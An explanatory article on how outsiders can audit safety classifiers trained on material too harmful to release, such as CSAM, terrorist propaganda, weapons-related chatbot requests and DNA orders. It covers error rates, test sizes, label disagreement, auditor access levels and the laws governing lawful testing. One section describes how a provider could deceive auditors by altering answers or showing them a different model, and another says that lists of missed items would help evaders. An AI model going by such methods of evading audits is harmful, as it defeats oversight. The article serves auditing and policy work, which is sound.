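# Independent auditing of safety classifiers trained on data too harmful to release

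## Which safety classifiers rest on data that cannot be released?

A safety classifier is a model that labels content as harmful or harmless so that it can be blocked, reported or reviewed. Social networks run such models on uploaded pictures and video, AI companies run them on chatbot conversations, and makers of synthetic DNA run similar software on customers' orders. Some of these tools depend on material that nobody may publish, such as terrorist propaganda, weapons knowledge or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In most of machine learning, an outsider who doubts a result can download the data and rerun the test. That is usually impossible with these classifiers, so the public depends on the developer's figures, which independent auditors try to check.

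A developer starts with examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible, and the model then classifies items that nobody has labelled. Thorn, an American non-profit that builds detectors for child sexual abuse material, compares this to an email filter that improves as users mark messages as spam.

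The labels are human judgements on which experts disagree, so a classifier's measured error rate partly reflects that disagreement. *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which specialists differed widely over whether pictures were indecent and how old the people in them were. Older adolescents were the hardest to judge. Biologists also disagree about labels. For *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (2024), Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues ran genetic sequences from three groups of regulated organisms through four screening tools. The results agreed for one group of viruses but conflicted for 11.1% of the sequences from the bacterium *Francisella tularensis*, often because the science or the regulations left a gene's status unclear.

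The trained model gives each item a score, commonly between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the item resembles the harmful examples. The operator chooses a threshold and flags every item that scores above it. Hive, a content moderation company that offers Thorn's text classifier, scores each message under several labels and compares the scores with a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Both error rates therefore depend on the threshold, and a published figure holds only for the threshold used to measure it.

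A model can also do well on its own training examples by memorising them, so a fair test needs examples it was not trained on. A withheld test set consists of labelled examples that someone else keeps for testing and the developer has never seen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came close to this with DNA screening software. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST mixed 499 harmful sequences with 500 harmless ones, removed the labels, sent the file to four developers and ran two more tools itself. The sequences themselves, however, came from public databases that several of the tools also use.

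### Four measures

Comparing a classifier's flags with the true labels gives four counts: harmful items flagged (true positives, TP), harmful items missed (false negatives, FN), harmless items flagged (false positives, FP) and harmless items passed (true negatives, TN). The basic measures are calculated from these counts.

- True positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN)
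- False positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless items that the classifier flags by mistake: FP / (FP + TN)
- Prevalence (π), the share of all items that are harmful in the place where the classifier runs: (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)
- Precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful: TP / (TP + FP)

Precision depends on the other three:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

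A British example shows why the definitions matter. In 2018 the government announced a detector for propaganda by Daesh, also known as Islamic State. The Home Office's *New technology to help fight terrorist content online* gave a detection rate of 94% "with 99.995% accuracy", and said that only 50 of a million randomly selected videos would need human review. Accuracy normally means the share of all items that a model labels correctly. But *Decision intelligence for counter terrorism*, by the company that built the detector (Faculty, then called ASI Data Science), gives 99.995% as the true negative rate, the share of harmless videos that the model passes. On that reading the false positive rate is 0.005%, which fits the 50 in a million.

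If one uploaded video in 10,000 is propaganda, a million uploads contain 100 propaganda videos. The model flags 94 of them and about 50 harmless videos, so roughly 65% of the videos it flags are propaganda (its precision). If only one video in a million is propaganda, the same model with the same two error rates still flags about 50 harmless videos, and its precision drops below 2%.

The NIST test results need the same correction, because half of the test's sequences were harmful, whereas Laird and colleagues report that screeners typically flag under 5% of real orders. Across the six tools, the true positive rate ranged from 95.2% to 99.8% and the false positive rate from zero to 3.3%. The tool with the 3.3% rate had a precision of about 97% on the test, but by the same formula its precision would be about 23% if one real order in a hundred were harmful. Even this estimate assumes that real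 harmless orders resemble the harmless half of the test. Of the six tools' 33 false positives, 17 came from one ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which has regulated relatives.

Measuring a classifier's false positive rate requires only harmless items, which are mostly easy to collect, but measuring its true positive rate requires harmful ones. An outsider with access to the classifier can therefore often measure its false positive rate without special permission, but not how much harmful material it misses.

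### Four families of classifier

Safer Predict is a widely used detector of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* describes image and video models trained on confirmed CSAM from trusted partners. The models are built to detect new material, which matching against a list of known files cannot find. Thorn's *Safer Impact Report 2026* says the company's software flagged more than 3.84 million files as potential new CSAM. Estimating how many of those files were CSAM would require knowing the software's precision.

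Academic researchers can seldom build or test anything comparable on their own. Laranjeira and colleagues write that police should remain the sole holders of abuse images, and that models trained on them usually stay private too. Only federal police experts had direct access to the Brazilian collection their project used, which held just over 2,000 images, some of them lawful. In Poland, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut worked with data from the public agency NASK-Dyżurnet. Their paper, *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), could present only false positive results, for neutral images and adult pornography, so readers cannot check how well the scheme detects abuse images. *Child Sexual Abuse Datasets*, a systematic review, found that the law leads researchers to use police collections or proxy data (real, lawful and harmless data that shares some feature with the harmful data), and that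 the field neglects to document either.

The Home Office model belongs to a second family of classifiers, which detect terrorist content. According to techUK (2022), a trade association, it recognises new propaganda videos as well as old ones and suits platforms of any size. Faculty's *Flagging extremist content online* (2018) set out to explain the general approach "without exposing the inner workings of the algorithm". An expert comment from the University of Kent praised the result but warned that revealing which videos the model missed would help the people who make them. It recommended keeping "the exact technology and performance secret" for the time being, which, if followed in full, would leave an auditor with almost nothing to publish.

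AI companies run a third kind of classifier on chatbot conversations, to stop requests for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity, and its second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier that examines the exchange. Anthropic measured how often the system refused requests during its first week on live traffic. Since nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, that refusal rate is close to the false positive rate and very unlikely to be below it. Live traffic does not give a true positive rate, because nobody knows how many harmful requests got through. The paper instead reports the number of serious vulnerabilities that human testers found per thousand attempts.

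The last family screens orders for synthetic DNA. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureDNA, which cuts each order into short overlapping pieces and looks for exact matches in a database of controlled sequences and predicted variants. This lookup involves no learned score, so SecureDNA is a safety classifier only in a loose sense. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that other products add machine learning to sequence comparison. The same error measures apply to all of these products.

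Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 real orders. It would have denied 0.272% of them unless the customer proved authorisation. Thirty of the denials, or 0.019% of all orders, were false alarms, so precision was about 93%. They observed no misses among the controlled sequences in the collection. The software is open source, but outsiders cannot read the database, and agreements with the DNA makers keep the customers' orders private.

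### Why the data stays closed

Five reasons for withholding recur, and they fall unevenly on the four families.

| | Criminal law | Harm to people depicted | Usefulness to attackers | State secrecy | Help to evaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images | Decisive: possession is itself a crime | Strong | Yes, as material for making more | No | Yes |
| Terrorist content | Partial, chiefly on circulation | Where victims appear | Yes, as working propaganda | Seldom | Strong |
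| Weapons-related chatbot requests | Partial, for controlled information | No | Strong | Strong for nuclear weapons | Yes |
| DNA orders | Seldom | No | For threats not yet public | Possible | Strong |

Where possessing the images is a crime, an auditor's good character and secure premises do not make it legal. Either the law has to grant permission, or the auditor has to test the classifier without ever holding the images. Even with legal permission, every further viewing intrudes on a victim, which favours automated tests in which nobody sees the images. Laranjeira and colleagues also withhold detailed numerical features computed from the images, because someone might misuse them to generate new material, and release only statistics about the whole collection.

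Vetting and signed agreements can help more when data is withheld because attackers could use it, since that risk depends on who gets the data. Security clearances already exist for state secrets, but they let the government choose the auditor.

Unlike other reasons for withholding data, the risk of helping evaders also applies to test results. A list of missed items is sensitive even when each item is already public, so the auditor can publish overall rates and withhold the list. In DNA screening, NIST could put its whole test set online, including the harmful half, because the sequences came from public databases. But SecureDNA keeps its database closed because knowing exactly what it covers would help someone get around it. Baum and colleagues add that governments might one day use such a system to screen for threats they have not publicly acknowledged, which would bring state secrecy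 into a field that has so far had little of it.

### Auditing, verification, replication and reproduction

People use the terms audit, verification, replication and reproduction loosely, but they require different amounts of access. In an audit, the broadest of the four, an outsider examines a tool, how its data is handled and the evidence for its performance, and reaches a judgement. Verification checks one stated claim, such as that a model flags 94% of propaganda videos at a false positive rate of 0.005%. In a replication with new data, the outsider collects new examples and checks whether the result still holds. Exact reproduction means running the same model on the same data with the same settings and getting the same numbers.

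Some tests of DNA screening software can be reproduced exactly. Laird and colleagues published their test sequences along with the version and command they used for SeqScreen, an open-source tool, so anyone can repeat that run. The SecureDNA test is harder to repeat because NIST queried a remote database on 23 July 2024, and that database changes over time. SecureDNA issues a signed, dated record that proves which database version screened an order, but repeating the test would still require the old version.

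Almost no one can exactly reproduce a CSAM classifier's results on the original images, and only the few bodies with lawful access to other images can attempt a replication. If a replication produced worse results, the developer's figure might be wrong or the new images might be harder to classify, and no one could tell which without seeing both collections.

### The case that abuse imagery defeats ordinary methods

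Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, argue that existing safety techniques depend on accessible data, transparency and forms of evaluation that the law and ethics of CSAM rule out. They write mainly about image generators that can produce new abuse material. They identify four difficulties: restrictions on data, restrictions on evaluation, offenders who adapt, and the psychological toll on anyone who has to view the material.

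Kale and colleagues argue that the usual safety methods are hard to apply to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Safety teams normally test a generator by trying to make it produce the forbidden output, but prompting a model for CSAM violates US law. They train filters on past misuse, but most organisations have no access to CSAM, and written guidelines or invented prompts may not match what offenders do. Researchers who study the internals of models would need a model trained on CSAM, and looking for one exposes them to risk. Kale and colleagues find only partial parallels elsewhere. Security clearances govern access to other government-sensitive data but not to CSAM. Medical records are also restricted, but they do not carry the same limits on evaluation or take the same toll on the people who handle them.

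Kale and colleagues complain that no public benchmark exists, even for organisations that do have access to CSAM. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI, also found no open benchmark for child safety. A company could use a private benchmark to improve its own tool, but outsiders could not use it to compare products. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that publication has drawbacks too. A fixed benchmark soon goes out of date as offenders change their methods, and public documentation of safeguards can lead offenders to the models that lack them. Little such documentation exists. Of 14 widely used image and video generators that they checked, five had no public model card (a document describing a model and its tests), and among the other nine, only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models addressed CSAM.

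Kale and colleagues also consider the opposing view, that child safety needs existing methods applied more consistently, because filtering, adversarial testing and monitoring work against every kind of harmful content. This objection has some force for classifiers. Testing a detector does not require creating new abuse images, and the Brazilian and Polish projects show that researchers can work on real material through a police force or public agency. Kale and colleagues' argument is much stronger for generators, where a successful test produces illegal material. But other groups cannot easily compare results obtained through a local agency, as Laranjeira and colleagues complained in 2022, and companies may have little incentive to let outside assessors in. Kale and colleagues want policymakers to fund institutions such as NIST to develop a way to benchmark safety tools publicly. They concede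 that letting vetted institutions test for CSAM would require strict rules against misuse and leaks.

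## What would an outside auditor have to show?

A developer who says that a safety classifier works is making several claims, and proving one may not prove the others. A company could honestly report error rates measured against bad labels, or accurate rates for a model it replaced last month. An auditor can separate five claims, which require different kinds of access.

| Claim | Access the auditor needs |
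|---|---|
| The reported error rates are true | Queries to the model, plus labelled harmless and harmful items |
| The labels behind the rates are right | The labelled items, and people qualified to judge them |
| The training data is what the developer says | The data, or records of its origin and use |
| Retraining gives a similar model | The data, the training code and settings, and computing power |
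| The tested model is the one in use | Queries to the live service, plus the weights or deployment records |

An auditor with query access can submit items and read the results but can't see inside the model. The model's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Records include training logs, supply agreements and notes on each release.

### Error rates when harm is rare

Suppose users upload 10 million images, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of the harmful images and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 90 / (90 + 10,000), or about 0.9%, so reviewers open roughly 111 harmless images for every harmful one. Catching all 100 harmful images would raise precision only to about 1%. For half of the flags to be right at a 90% true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about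 nine in a million.

The same classifier labels 99.9% of the images correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would label 99.999% correctly. In December 2024 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published a provisional list of test measures for detection tools that included both accuracy and the true positive rate, which would be zero for a program that flagged nothing.

Ofcom accepted that harmful content is rare on most services but said it might still put a larger share of it into a test set. This is sensible because a realistic set of 10,000 images would probably contain no harmful ones. As with NIST's DNA screening test, the auditor then needs an estimate of prevalence to recalculate precision for real use, and that estimate can be hard to get. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) reviews the EU rules that let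 messaging services scan voluntarily for CSAM. Patrick Breyer, who opposes the scanning, quotes the Commission's report in his *Chat control evaluation report* and says the Commission conceded that "available data are insufficient" to judge proportionality.

### How many test items are enough?

An auditor who tests a classifier on n harmless items and sees no false positives can say, with 95% confidence, that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. This is because a classifier with false positive rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of producing no false positives, and that chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Supporting a claim of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless items. Supporting the Home Office's figure of 0.005% for its propaganda detector would take 60,000, and supporting a rate of one in a million would take 3 million.

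Those are minimum sizes. A classifier whose true false positive rate is exactly 0.1% would get through 3,000 harmless items without a false positive only one time in 20, so an honest developer would usually fail a test that small. A single false positive raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would need about 4,700 items to support the same claim. The NIST test of DNA screening software had 500 harmless sequences, so a result with no false positives shows only that the false positive rate is probably below 0.6%. If one real order in a hundred were harmful, only about 62% of the orders flagged by a tool with a 0.6% rate would be harmful.

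The formula also assumes that the test items are independent and drawn at random from the material the classifier will process in use. A thousand frames from one video amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Errors also cluster, as they did around one strain of *E. coli* in the NIST test.

The choice of harmless items in a test set can change the measured false positive rate more than their number does. Ofcom wants test sets to include extra "near-neighbours", harmless items that share telling features with harmful ones, as adult pornography does with CSAM. If 2% of a service's images are adult pornography, and a classifier wrongly flags 4% of those but only 0.02% of everything else, its overall false positive rate is 0.1%, and four-fifths of its false positives are pornography. On a harmless test set that was half pornography, the same classifier would have a false positive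 rate of 2%. Both figures are correct, but readers can learn very little from either unless the auditor also describes the mix of images.

A true positive rate measured on only a few harmful items is imprecise. If a classifier catches 90 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 95%. That range includes both the Home Office's 94% and a much worse 83%. Narrowing it to plus or minus two percentage points takes about 860 harmful items, and plus or minus one point takes about 3,500, more than the whole Brazilian police collection described earlier. Breaking results down by the victim's age or the type of abuse widens the interval further, because each group has fewer items. If the classifier catches 18 out of 20 in one age group, the interval runs from 68% to 99%.

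### Are the labels right?

These calculations assume the labels are correct. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images labelled harmless, but 20 of them are harmful. The classifier from the first example flags about 10 of the 9,980 harmless images and 18 of the 20 mislabelled ones. The auditor counts 28 false positives and reports a rate of 0.28%, nearly three times the true rate.

Mislabelled images inflate the measured false positive rate more for better classifiers. A perfect one would flag all 20 mislabelled images and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.2%, so nobody could use this test set to confirm a claimed rate of one in a million. A classifier that caught only half of all harmful images would score about 0.2% and look better than the one that catches 90%, even though both have an actual false positive rate of 0.1%. Harmless images mislabelled as harmful lower the measured true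 positive rate. If five of 100 "harmful" images are harmless, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful images will seem to catch about 86%.

For a dataset too large to check in full, Ofcom proposed inspecting a random sample. That works for common errors but not for rare ones. A random sample of 500 from the 10,000 images would miss all 20 bad labels more than a third of the time. Rechecking only the images on which the label and the classifier disagree takes far less work, because there are just 28 of them, and 18 of those have the wrong label.

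Ordinary photographs show the same pattern. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 103 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard test collection that people have relabelled twice. By one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. However, rechecking only the disagreements favours the developer, because it can remove false positives from the count but never add misses. The two mislabelled images that the classifier passed are harmful, but they would still be counted as harmless. An auditor also needs to recheck a random sample of the agreements, ideally with reviewers who do not know what the classifier decided.

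Reviewers also disagree with one another. The two ImageNet relabellings agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of images, which mostly show animals and household objects. In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2017), Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues had one researcher and four police employees in the UK code images from a single criminal case. Each pair of coders shared between 1,212 and 2,233 images. They agreed on 87% to 95% of them, mainly because most were plainly not indecent images of children. Of the images that at least one coder in a pair classed as indecent, both classed only 30% to 60% that way. Kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.39 to 0.73, and only four of the ten pairs reached the level that the researchers considered acceptable.

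The four police employees did not analyse such images in their regular jobs, so specialists might agree with each other more often. But the main difficulty was again judging the age of adolescents, and training would not remove it. One coder said she might have classed borderline images differently on another day. Analysts at hotlines, which take public reports of CSAM, verify labels as part of their work, but they face the same difficulty. An auditor can at least report separate error rates for images on which all reviewers agreed and images on which they disagreed.

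Having another AI model do the checking would spare people from looking at the images, but it may not be reliable. On one set of difficult photographs, a human annotator's labels implied that 10% of the original labels were wrong. Two AI judges in Guo's study put the figure at 4% and missed most of the errors.

### What did the model learn from, and would it turn out the same again?

Few collections of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) exist, so an auditor's test set may include material the classifier was trained on. Ofcom warned that developers might already have trained on much of the material it could obtain for testing. It suggested extra tests on data collected after the developer submits the tool. An auditor who knew exactly which data the developer had trained on could remove the overlap from the test set.

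An auditor can learn little about a model's training data by querying it. Membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in that data, can sometimes show that the model was trained on a particular image. But the auditor must already have the image to run the test, and no number of tests can rule out that the data also came from other sources. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists the evaluation methods that each kind of access permits, and even auditors with the model's weights can examine training data only if the developer opens up the data or its documentation. The paper also cites researchers who found child abuse content that others had overlooked in widely used training sets. An auditor who collects millions of supposedly harmless images from the web could likewise end up holding illegal ones.

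If nobody is allowed to share the data, the auditor has to work from records such as supply agreements, dates, counts for each label and digital fingerprints of the files. These records can expose a contradiction, such as a police force denying that it supplied the images a developer credits to it. They cannot prove that the training run used the listed files and no others, unless the training logs link the run to those files. Ofcom's *Draft minimum standards of accuracy* rely on an audit-based assessment, which grades the evidence a developer submits about its own tool, so the quality of those records matters a great deal.

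Retraining the model on the same data would be a more direct check, but two models with the same error rate can still make different decisions on individual items. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a detector of toxic text 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting numbers and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as an existing model. For 34% of the test items, at least two of those versions gave conflicting decisions. Among 16 versions of a second detector, the figure was 24%.

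Those percentages grow with the number of versions, since an item counts if even one model disagrees. For an auditor who retrains a classifier once, the more useful figure is the average disagreement between two versions, which was 8.3% for the first detector and 6.9% for the second. The test texts were also unusually hard, and much of their toxic content was only implied. Even so, versions sometimes conflicted on texts that all the human annotators had labelled the same way. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), an early study of such conflicts, argued that developers should report them just as they report test errors.

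When harm is rare, overall agreement is a poor test of how similar two classifiers are. Two versions of the classifier in the first example could each flag about 10,000 harmless images, with none in common, and still agree on 99.8% of all 10 million. An auditor should therefore compare which items each version flags. If the overlap is small, the auditor learns little from one version about which users the next will wrongly flag, even when their error rates are the same.

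### Is it the model in use?

Developers update their models and operators move thresholds, so a test result can soon be out of date. An auditor who can only query the model also depends on the developer to pass on its real answers, and *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) points out that a provider can return different ones. If the error rate is low, a provider would need to change very few answers to hide the errors. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about ten false positives on 10,000 harmless items, and changing those ten answers would give it a perfect record on those items.

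*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors build a statistical signature of the model they test and compare it with the deployed one. For a safety classifier, the auditor could send the same harmless images to the test copy and to the live service, and compare the scores. Differences would reveal an accidental mix-up or an unannounced update. If the live service shows only whether it blocked an image, the comparison is much weaker, because two quite different models would both pass nearly all harmless images. A developer intent on deception might also recognise the auditor's account and show it the tested model. Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware are attempts to prevent this.

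### How much access should auditors get?

In 2024 the debate was mainly about whether queries were enough for an audit, and Casper and colleagues argued that they were not. They distinguished black-box access (queries only), grey-box access (some internal information), white-box access (everything inside the model) and "outside-the-box" access to data, code, documents and internal test results. Auditors can find failures with queries, but there are too many possible inputs to rule failures out that way. With the weights, auditors can search systematically for inputs that break the model and study its parts separately.

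*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended query access as the minimum for any audit, emphasising that queries provide concrete evidence about the actual system and that an auditor can use them without understanding how the model works. That defence holds only if the provider passes on the system's answers unaltered. Queries are enough to measure a safety classifier's average error rates if the auditor has suitable test items. Access to the weights matters more for finding out how badly the classifier can fail when someone is trying to defeat it. The weights provide almost no further information about the labels or training data, so when the training data is secret, an auditor may learn more from good records than from the weights.

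Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with access to safety classifiers would learn about weaknesses that could help adversaries if the information leaked. They think companies can manage this risk with restricted interfaces, secure rooms and confidentiality agreements.

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, ranging from queries with minimal information to full model access with comprehensive information. They treat time separately, because an evaluator with generous access may still have only days to use it. Two outside groups had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that an EU code of practice expects developers of models that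 could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

Brundage and colleagues grade the audit as a whole by how much confidence it justifies, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They intend the levels for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and their cost estimates are very rough.

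| Level | Duration | What the auditor can use | What could still escape | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, sample logs, parts of the training data, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more |
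| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They recommended it as the minimum for advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors check that the tested model is the deployed one. At that level, they also rerun a sample of the company's tests, which can expose a company that published only its best results. None of the four levels includes retraining the model.

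The scale assumes that a company can open its files to an auditor if it chooses to. A developer of CSAM classifiers may not be legally able to, and requiring full access to the training data would make AAL-3 impossible for most auditors. The developer could still reach a high standard on its logs, release records and the identity of the deployed model. A single overall grade would hide that difference, so an audit of such a classifier should grade each of the five claims separately.

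### What lawful data alone can test

An auditor can use harmless images to put an upper limit on the false positive rate and to help check whether the live service matches the tested copy. Reviewers can also recheck the labels on those images. For CSAM, everything else requires the harmful material, access through someone who may lawfully hold it, or trust in the developer's records. This includes measuring the true positive rate, checking the labels on harmful items and the contents of the training data, and retraining the classifier.

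An operator's own reviewers cannot tell how many harmful images a classifier misses by checking only the ones it flags. If they confirm 90 harmful images among the flags from 10 million uploads, the classifier may have missed 10 others or 810. Its true positive rate would be 90% in the first case and 10% in the second, but its precision would be the same. If it missed 10, reviewers would have to check about 2.6 million of the nearly 10 million unflagged images to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

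## Who may lawfully test on illegal or hazardous material?

To measure how many abuse images a classifier misses, an auditor needs to test it on abuse images. Possessing them is a crime in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union unless an exception applies, and the exceptions mostly cover police, hotlines and regulators. A university researcher has no defence in American federal law and only one that is risky to rely on in English law. In the EU, whether a researcher has a defence depends on the country.

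### Possession and its exceptions

US federal law bans knowingly possessing, receiving, distributing or producing CSAM, and opening it online to view it. The ban covers images of real children, images altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer would take for a real child. Someone who comes across the material has a defence only if they had fewer than three images, showed them to nobody but the police, and promptly destroyed or reported them. This defence would not cover a useful test set, which has hundreds of images, and the statute makes no exception for research.

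Online services must report the CSAM they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house, and keep the reported content for a year. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes NCMEC as the only group the federal government has authorised to handle the material. Even Thorn depends on partners who may store and review it. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for those partners to tell them what went wrong. An American auditor without such a partner cannot measure a true positive rate on real images.

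In England and Wales, possessing an indecent photograph of a child and making one are separate offences. A person charged with possession can argue that they had a "legitimate reason". In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), which involved a university lecturer, the High Court accepted that genuine research could be such a reason, but it told courts to be sceptical and to ask whether the researcher had any alternative to holding the material. This defence is not available for making, which courts treat as including downloading a file or knowingly opening it on a screen. An auditor who copied a test set onto a new computer would therefore need a different defence.

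Parliament has provided a few defences for making child abuse images. One protects people who need to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, and another protects the intelligence agencies. An academic testing a classifier could argue that the work helps to prevent crime, but would have to make that argument in court as a defendant. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, has more legal protection because prosecutors and police chiefs have agreed in a memorandum how they will treat people who handle images in order to report them. Realistic AI-generated images fall under the same offences, since the law also covers any "pseudo-photograph" that appears to be a photograph. British and American law differ on this point, as *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) argues.

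EU law leaves more to national governments. A 2011 directive requires member states to criminalise producing, distributing, accessing or possessing child sexual abuse material "without right". According to its preamble, that phrase allows but does not require governments to provide a defence for scientific work. Irish law has a defence for people who prove they held the material for genuine research. German law instead exempts state tasks, work agreed with a state body, and official or professional duties, so a German laboratory would be safest with an agreement from the police. A test that moved images between the two countries would have to be lawful in both.

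### Ofcom and its contractors

Section 214 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* added a defence to the charge of making an image. It covers anyone who made the image for Ofcom's online safety work while a member of Ofcom, employed or engaged by it, or assisting it with that work. A university laboratory that Ofcom hired to test a detector would qualify, but it would not have the defence if it later repeated the test on its own initiative to check whether Ofcom was right.

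Ofcom can therefore test detectors on real images, although its draft standards rely on developers' own evidence. Nobody has an equivalent right to check Ofcom, which matters more now that Ofcom is about to make such detectors compulsory. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that rules finalised on 16 November will require large platforms to use tools that find previously unseen CSAM in content that users share publicly. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

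### Britain's authorised testers

In November 2025 the British government proposed a second exception, for people who test AI models. Lord Hanson, a government minister, explained in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies risked prosecution if they tested whether a model could produce CSAM, and so could not tell when their safeguards failed. An earlier version of the bill already allowed authorised tests for abuse images. The new version also covered extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and material other than images, such as advice on grooming.

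The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111, in force since 29 June, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations creating a defence for testers whom the Secretary of State has authorised. Nobody can use the defence until those regulations are made, and both Houses of Parliament would have to approve them. None appear to exist as of early December 2026.

The Act does not list who may apply. The UK government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF. A Home Office paper from the same day, *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, adds that the Secretary of State could authorise officials in government departments. Neither document mentions universities, but the Act does not exclude them.

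Most of the conditions are still open too. Under the Act, the regulations can do the following:

- attach conditions to an authorisation, or leave the Secretary of State to set them case by case
- allow the Secretary of State to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation
- charge testers for the cost of the scheme
- make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions

The government also promised to set up a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on individual authorisations, which the Home Office compares in its memorandum to a contractual or regulatory process.

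The definition of testing is the main difficulty for an auditor of safety classifiers. Section 111 covers tests of whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. An authorised tester could therefore try to get abuse images out of an image generator, and would learn whether the generator's built-in classifier blocks them. A detector that scans users' uploads creates nothing, so testing its true positive rate seems to fall outside the definition. Ministers can change the list of offences that the defence covers but not this definition, so extending the scheme to detectors would probably take another Act.

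The same Act makes it a crime to make, possess or supply an image generator built or adapted for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. Ofcom and people assisting it also have a defence to this offence. An official copy of the Act from August 2026 listed the offence as not yet in force. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who adapt models. Developers may not feel safe everywhere, however. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) says that merely providing a general-purpose generator can expose companies and researchers to criminal charges when users misuse it.

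### Proposals to protect American testers

The United States has no scheme like the British one. A Stanford University study of AI-generated CSAM, published in July 2025, found that legal risk was holding back tests at companies that build mainstream AI models. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that the organisation would do more of this testing if it knew which parts were lawful.

The study draws on interviews, so it shows what people in the field fear rather than how often prosecutors have charged testers. Its interviewees included staff at NCMEC and online platforms, but Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a policy brief from the same project, notes that the researchers could not get interviews with firms that sell testing services. Those firms would know a good deal about what testers do in practice. Few companies discuss the subject publicly, though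 Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material.

Riana Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote the study, wants Congress to pass a narrow "safe harbour", a law that would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She also considered weaker measures. The Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute responsible testers, much as it did in 2022 for security researchers who probe computer systems in good faith. The president could also issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either one. A company could make a private agreement with the department, but this would not work for a whole industry. Arkansas has added an exception for testing to its own law, but the exception gives no protection against federal charges.

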